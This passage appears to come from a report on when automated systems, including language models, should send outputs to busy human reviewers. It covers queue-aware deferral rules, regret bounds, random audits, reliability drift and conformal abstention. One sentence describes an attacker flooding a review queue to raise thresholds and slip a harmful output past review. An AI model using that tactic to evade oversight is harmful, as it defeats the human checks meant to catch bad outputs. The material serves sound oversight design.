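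The model that Lykouris and Weng first posted in 2024 doesn't use a fixed band. When a post arrives, the software keeps or removes it for now, choosing the option with the lower expected loss. It sends the post to review only if the loss that review could prevent outweighs the congestion the post would add.

Let *r* be the expected loss per period from the automatic decision (the last column of the table), and let *ℓ* be the post's lifetime, after which nobody views it. Without a review, the expected loss is *rℓ*. The software estimates congestion by *Q*, the number of posts of the same kind already waiting, and admits the post if

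*βrℓ* ≥ *Q*.

The weight *β* converts the loss into a queue length. The paper sets it at 1/√(*KL*), where *K* is the number of kinds and *L* is the longest lifetime. With the three kinds above and lifetimes of 100 periods, *β* is about 0.058. The software then admits B posts while no more than 28 of them are waiting, and C posts while no more than 17 are. It admits an A post only if no other A post is waiting. The rule needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing, because the queue length reflects how scarce reviewers are.

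When a reviewer becomes free, the software scores each kind of post by multiplying the number waiting by the speed at which people can review that kind. The reviewer gets the oldest post of the kind with the highest score. If 20 texts are waiting and a reviewer can handle 30 an hour, texts score 600. If 15 videos are waiting and a reviewer can handle 10 an hour, videos score 150, so the reviewer gets a text. Once only four texts remain, texts score 120 and a video comes next. Severity matters indirectly, since the software lets more posts of a harmful kind join the queue, which raises that kind's score.

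Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on the method's *regret*, which is how much worse it does per period than an idealised planner. The planner has the same reviewers but knows in advance how much work will arrive, and loses nothing while admitted posts wait. The average regret is at most of the order of

*w*√(*KL*) + *K*,

where *w* is the number of periods over which the planner can shift reviewer time. If posts live 100 times as long, the main term grows only tenfold. By contrast, the regret from using software alone can grow 100-fold, and so can the regret from sending everything to people. No fixed deterministic rule can improve on the square root in every setting.

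A simple case proves that sending everything to people fails. One post arrives each period, and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The queue grows steadily, so reviewers soon spend their time on posts that nobody views any more. They would do more good by ignoring half the posts and deciding the others promptly.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, reviewers had time for roughly 63% of posts, and the number of reviewers fell from nine to two in a fifth of the periods. The method's regret stayed close to zero. The alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue.

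Real posts come in too many kinds for each to have its own queue, so a later version groups kinds that take about the same time to review. All the versions assume that the platform knows how long each post will attract views, and that reviewers are always right. The software also decides whether to admit a post only once, when it arrives. If it leaves a post out of the queue in a busy hour, it doesn't reconsider that post when the queue empties an hour later. A platform could keep a list of such posts and return to those that people still view.

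### When the experts who check a language model are busy

A flagged post can stay public while it awaits review, but someone who asks a language model a question may have to wait for the answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either releases the model's answer or holds the question for an expert. Its method, KL-PBD, estimates how often the model is right at each level of confidence and accounts for the expert's backlog.

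Let *c* be the cost of a wrong answer and *h* the chance that the answer is correct. Releasing it has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *h*). Sending the question to the expert costs *M*(*b*), where *b* is the number of questions already waiting. This includes the expert's time, the wait for this question, and the extra delay for later ones. The expert should get the question if *c*(1 − *h*) is greater than *M*(*b*), or equivalently if

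*h* < 1 − *M*(*b*)/*c*.

If *c* is 10 and *M* is 1, the threshold is 0.9, so the system sends the expert every answer with less than a 90% chance of being correct. If a longer backlog raises *M* to 4, the threshold falls to 0.6. Releasing an answer with an 80% chance of being correct has an expected loss of 2 in both cases, so the system sends it for review when *M* is 1 but not when *M* is 4.

Saketos and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). Two small models from the Qwen family answered each question 20 times, and the confidence level was the share of answers that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. A new question arrived every round, but the expert finished reviewing one in about 35% of rounds.

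These settings make the threshold very sensitive to the queue. For the last question in a run, when no later ones remain to be delayed, the cost of review works out at

*M*(*b*) = 0.25 + 0.03(*b* + 0.65)/0.35.

The threshold is highest, at 69%, when no questions are waiting. It falls to 9% when seven are waiting, so the system releases almost anything.

Agreement between answers was a useful guide to accuracy in mathematics but a poor one in medicine. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was still right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that treated agreement as the true chance of being correct did about as well as KL-PBD on the mathematics questions over 100,000 rounds. On the medical questions, its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a variant that is less cautious about limited evidence. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret for both models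 on all three sets of questions.

The researchers also prove that KL-PBD's total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per question shrinks. But the expert in these tests was an answer key with a simulated delay. Its answers were always correct, and the delay was no longer for hard questions than for easy ones.

### Where a reviewer helps most

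Reviewers make mistakes too, often on the same cases that are hard for the software, so the software's chance of being wrong is a poor guide to where a person would help. Suppose the software is right 55% of the time on one kind of case and reviewers are right 60% of the time. On another kind, the software is right 80% of the time and reviewers 98%. A rule based on the software's uncertainty would send reviewers the first kind, but they would prevent more than three times as many errors by reviewing the second.

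*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) derives the best rule for assigning tasks when each person or AI system must handle a fixed share. If reviewers can take 10% of cases, they should get the 10% where their advantage over the software is greatest. With several reviewers or systems, the rule subtracts a penalty from each one's expected accuracy and assigns the case to the one with the highest result. The penalty is larger for those in greatest demand, which keeps the best specialist free for the cases where that person makes the most difference.

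To use this rule, an organisation needs to know how accurate its reviewers are on each kind of case. It can find out by giving some cases to two people, or by mixing in cases with known answers, though both take up reviewer time.

### Errors that nobody sees

When a system releases an output without review, its operators usually don't find out whether the output was right. Some recipients complain, but many don't notice mistakes. The operators therefore get feedback mainly on outputs already considered doubtful, a problem known as *selective feedback*.

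A few lucky early results can permanently stop a system from sending a type of question to reviewers. Suppose a model is right only half the time on questions about drug doses, but its first three reviewed answers are correct, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening. A system that relies on the average so far estimates the model's accuracy at 100% and stops sending these questions to an expert, so it gets no more evidence that could correct the estimate. In the tests by Saketos and colleagues, a version of their method that used plain averages had this problem.

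KL-PBD instead uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the evidence, so it treats answers to an unfamiliar kind of question as unreliable until experts have checked enough of them. With the settings for a run of 100,000 rounds, three correct answers out of three give an estimate of only about 1%. The estimate passes 60% after 28 correct answers in a row, and 90% after 133. This caution uses a lot of expert time at the start, which explains why the less cautious KL-PBD+ did better.

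Favouring uncertain cases can still leave a whole category of content unreviewed. In an example from Lykouris and Weng, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts attract views for much longer. Reviewing a text post therefore always looks more valuable than reviewing a video, even on the most generous estimate of what a video review could achieve. In their simulation, reviewers saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrived. The software had no evidence about whether videos were harmful, so it left them all up.

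Lykouris and Weng's solution is to reserve a review slot for learning. If the software can't tell whether a kind of post is harmful on average, it puts one such post at the front of the queue, and adds another only after a reviewer has decided the first. The number of these reviews grows with the logarithm of time, so in the long run they take little reviewer time from other cases. Lykouris and Weng prefer this to permanently setting aside some reviewers to label posts, because those reviewers couldn't help during a surge.

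Both methods gradually stop checking kinds of output that have proved reliable. This is reasonable if error rates stay the same, as both models assume. But error rates could rise if the developer updates the AI model or attackers find a new trick, and the system would then keep releasing bad outputs based on old evidence.

*Random audits* can reveal such changes because they run continuously. Suppose software releases 50,000 outputs a week without review, and people check 500 of them chosen at random. If they find 5 bad ones, the best estimate is that about 500 bad outputs went out that week, though the true number could plausibly be from 160 to 1,200. If they find none, there could still be up to about 300.

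Audits take reviewers away from a queue that is already behind. If 15% of flagged outputs are bad, as in the example at the start of the report, the same 500 reviews would have caught about 75 bad outputs in the queue instead of 5. The organisation catches about 70 fewer bad outputs that week, but learns about an error that might otherwise continue for months. This is easier to justify for software that makes thousands of decisions a day than for a small system whose users quickly report mistakes.

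An organisation can save reviewer time in audits by sampling risky outputs more often. If reviewers check one in 10 of the riskier releases and one in 200 of the others, each bad output they find counts as 10 in the estimated total if it came from the riskier group and 200 if it came from the other. The sample within each group must still be random, because a sample of outputs that users complained about would mostly show which mistakes users notice.

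### When the software becomes less reliable

A model can easily lose accuracy while reviewers are scarce. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study what they call *reliability drift*, in which the same risk score starts to mean a higher chance of error. A fraud detector may drift because criminals change their methods. Retraining it can take days or weeks, and until then the organisation can only change which cases it sends to people.

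In their model, software sends a case to review if the expected cost of deciding automatically is at least the cost of the review plus the congestion it adds. Backlog raises the threshold for review, as in the earlier models. Drift makes each automatic decision riskier, which is a reason to review more, but it also keeps reviewers busier for as long as it lasts, which is a reason to save their time. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold should fall only if the added risk is the larger effect, which they expect where errors are very costly.

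In one simulation, an automatic decision on a task with risk score *s* carries a penalty of 50*s*² normally and 100*s*² during drift. At a score of 0.3, the penalty rises from 4.5 to 9. If a review carries a penalty of 6, including congestion, the software should decide the task automatically in normal times and send it to a person during drift.

They compared three policies for a system that receives ten tasks a minute:

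| Policy | Average cost | Tasks waiting or under review | Severe error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the backlog only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the backlog and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Adjusting to the backlog seems to account for about 97% of the saving, but the fixed threshold used for comparison was poorly chosen. It left the five reviewers with an average of 0.22 tasks between them, so they were idle more than 95% of the time. On the paper's assumptions, reviewing every score above a fixed threshold of 0.29 would have kept them busy about three-quarters of the time. The table therefore provides little evidence of how a well-chosen fixed threshold would perform.

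The more useful comparison is between the two adaptive policies, where responding to drift reduced costs by only 3.5% but cut severe errors by almost half. The model assumes that the organisation knows at once when drift begins. In practice, statistical tests can show that the inputs have changed, but people usually have to check some outputs to find out whether the software now makes more mistakes.

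### Loosening the error allowance

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) suggests adjusting the software's error allowance according to how many reviews people can do. It uses *conformal prediction*, a method in which software gives a set of possible labels instead of one. The organisation chooses an error allowance, such as 10%, and the method sets its thresholds so that the correct label is in the set at least 90% of the time. The software decides if the set contains only "good" or only "bad", and a person decides if it contains both labels or neither.

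A method can meet its overall target and still give very poor results on rare cases. In tests on 15 datasets, including loans, card fraud and truck faults, the standard method aimed to include the correct label for 90% of all cases, but on average did so for only 30.5% of the rare ones. For failures in truck air-pressure systems, the share could fall below 1%, and the method still met its overall target because these faults were so uncommon. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the average for rare cases to 92.2%.

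The improvement required far more human work. Separate thresholds sent 38.3% of cases to people, and a version designed to reduce the harm from errors sent 71.9%. Few organisations could review that many, so Singh and colleagues propose raising the error allowance when the queue is full, so that fewer sets contain both labels.

Raising the allowance may not always reduce the number of reviews. Every experiment kept it at 10%, so the effect of raising it is untested. A higher allowance produces smaller sets, which are more likely to be empty, and the software sends empty sets to people too. If a model already separates good cases from bad ones well, raising the allowance could therefore lead to more reviews. An organisation should measure the effect on past data before relying on it in a surge.

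Raising the allowance weakens the guarantee, even if it shortens the queue. With an allowance of 10%, the software may on average label up to 100 of every 1,000 bad outputs as good. Raising the allowance to 15% during a busy week increases that limit to 150.

### Should protection depend on how busy reviewers are?

The main objection to all these adaptive rules is that they treat identical cases differently. A harmful post may get a review on Monday but not on Friday, only because more people posted on Friday. The person it harms can reasonably ask why they should get less protection because other people posted more. Surges may also come when mistakes matter most, such as during riots or an election. And an attacker could flood the queue with junk to raise the threshold, then send the output they want to get past review.

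Fixed thresholds don't guarantee equal treatment either. In the earlier example, the doubled workload adds 400 cases a day to the backlog. After five days, 2,000 cases are waiting and a new one takes more than three days to reach a reviewer. The software applies the same threshold to Friday's post as to Monday's, but most of the audience for Friday's post has seen it by the time a reviewer does. If reviewers hurry instead, Friday's post gets a less careful review.

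This reply is strong for posts and other outputs that quickly lose importance, but much weaker for a patent application, where a late review can be as good as an early one. If waiting does little harm, it is fairer to keep the threshold fixed and let the queue grow, provided it will shrink again.

An organisation can require human review of the gravest cases, however long the queue is. Wang and Rachev do this in their model by capping the risk that software may accept alone. Anything above the cap goes to a person. The threshold for less risky cases can still move, so those cases absorb the effects of a surge. On social media, credible threats and intimate images posted without consent would be good candidates for mandatory review.

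The organisation needs enough reviewers to keep this promise. Suppose ten cases arrive each minute and reviewers can handle six. Normally three of the ten are grave enough to be above the floor, but during drift eight are. If drift takes up a fifth of the time, the required work averages four cases a minute, so reviewers can catch up after each episode. If drift takes up 70% of the time, the average is 6.5, and the queue of grave cases grows without limit. Wang and Rachev show that no choice of thresholds can prevent this. The organisation has to hire more reviewers, accept fewer cases or give up the floor.

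A floor also depends on the software recognising which cases are grave, so some of the random audits should cover outputs that the software released during surges. If the software also records the threshold in force for each decision, the organisation can count the bad outputs that were released only because reviewers were busy, and compare the harm those outputs did with the cost of hiring more reviewers.
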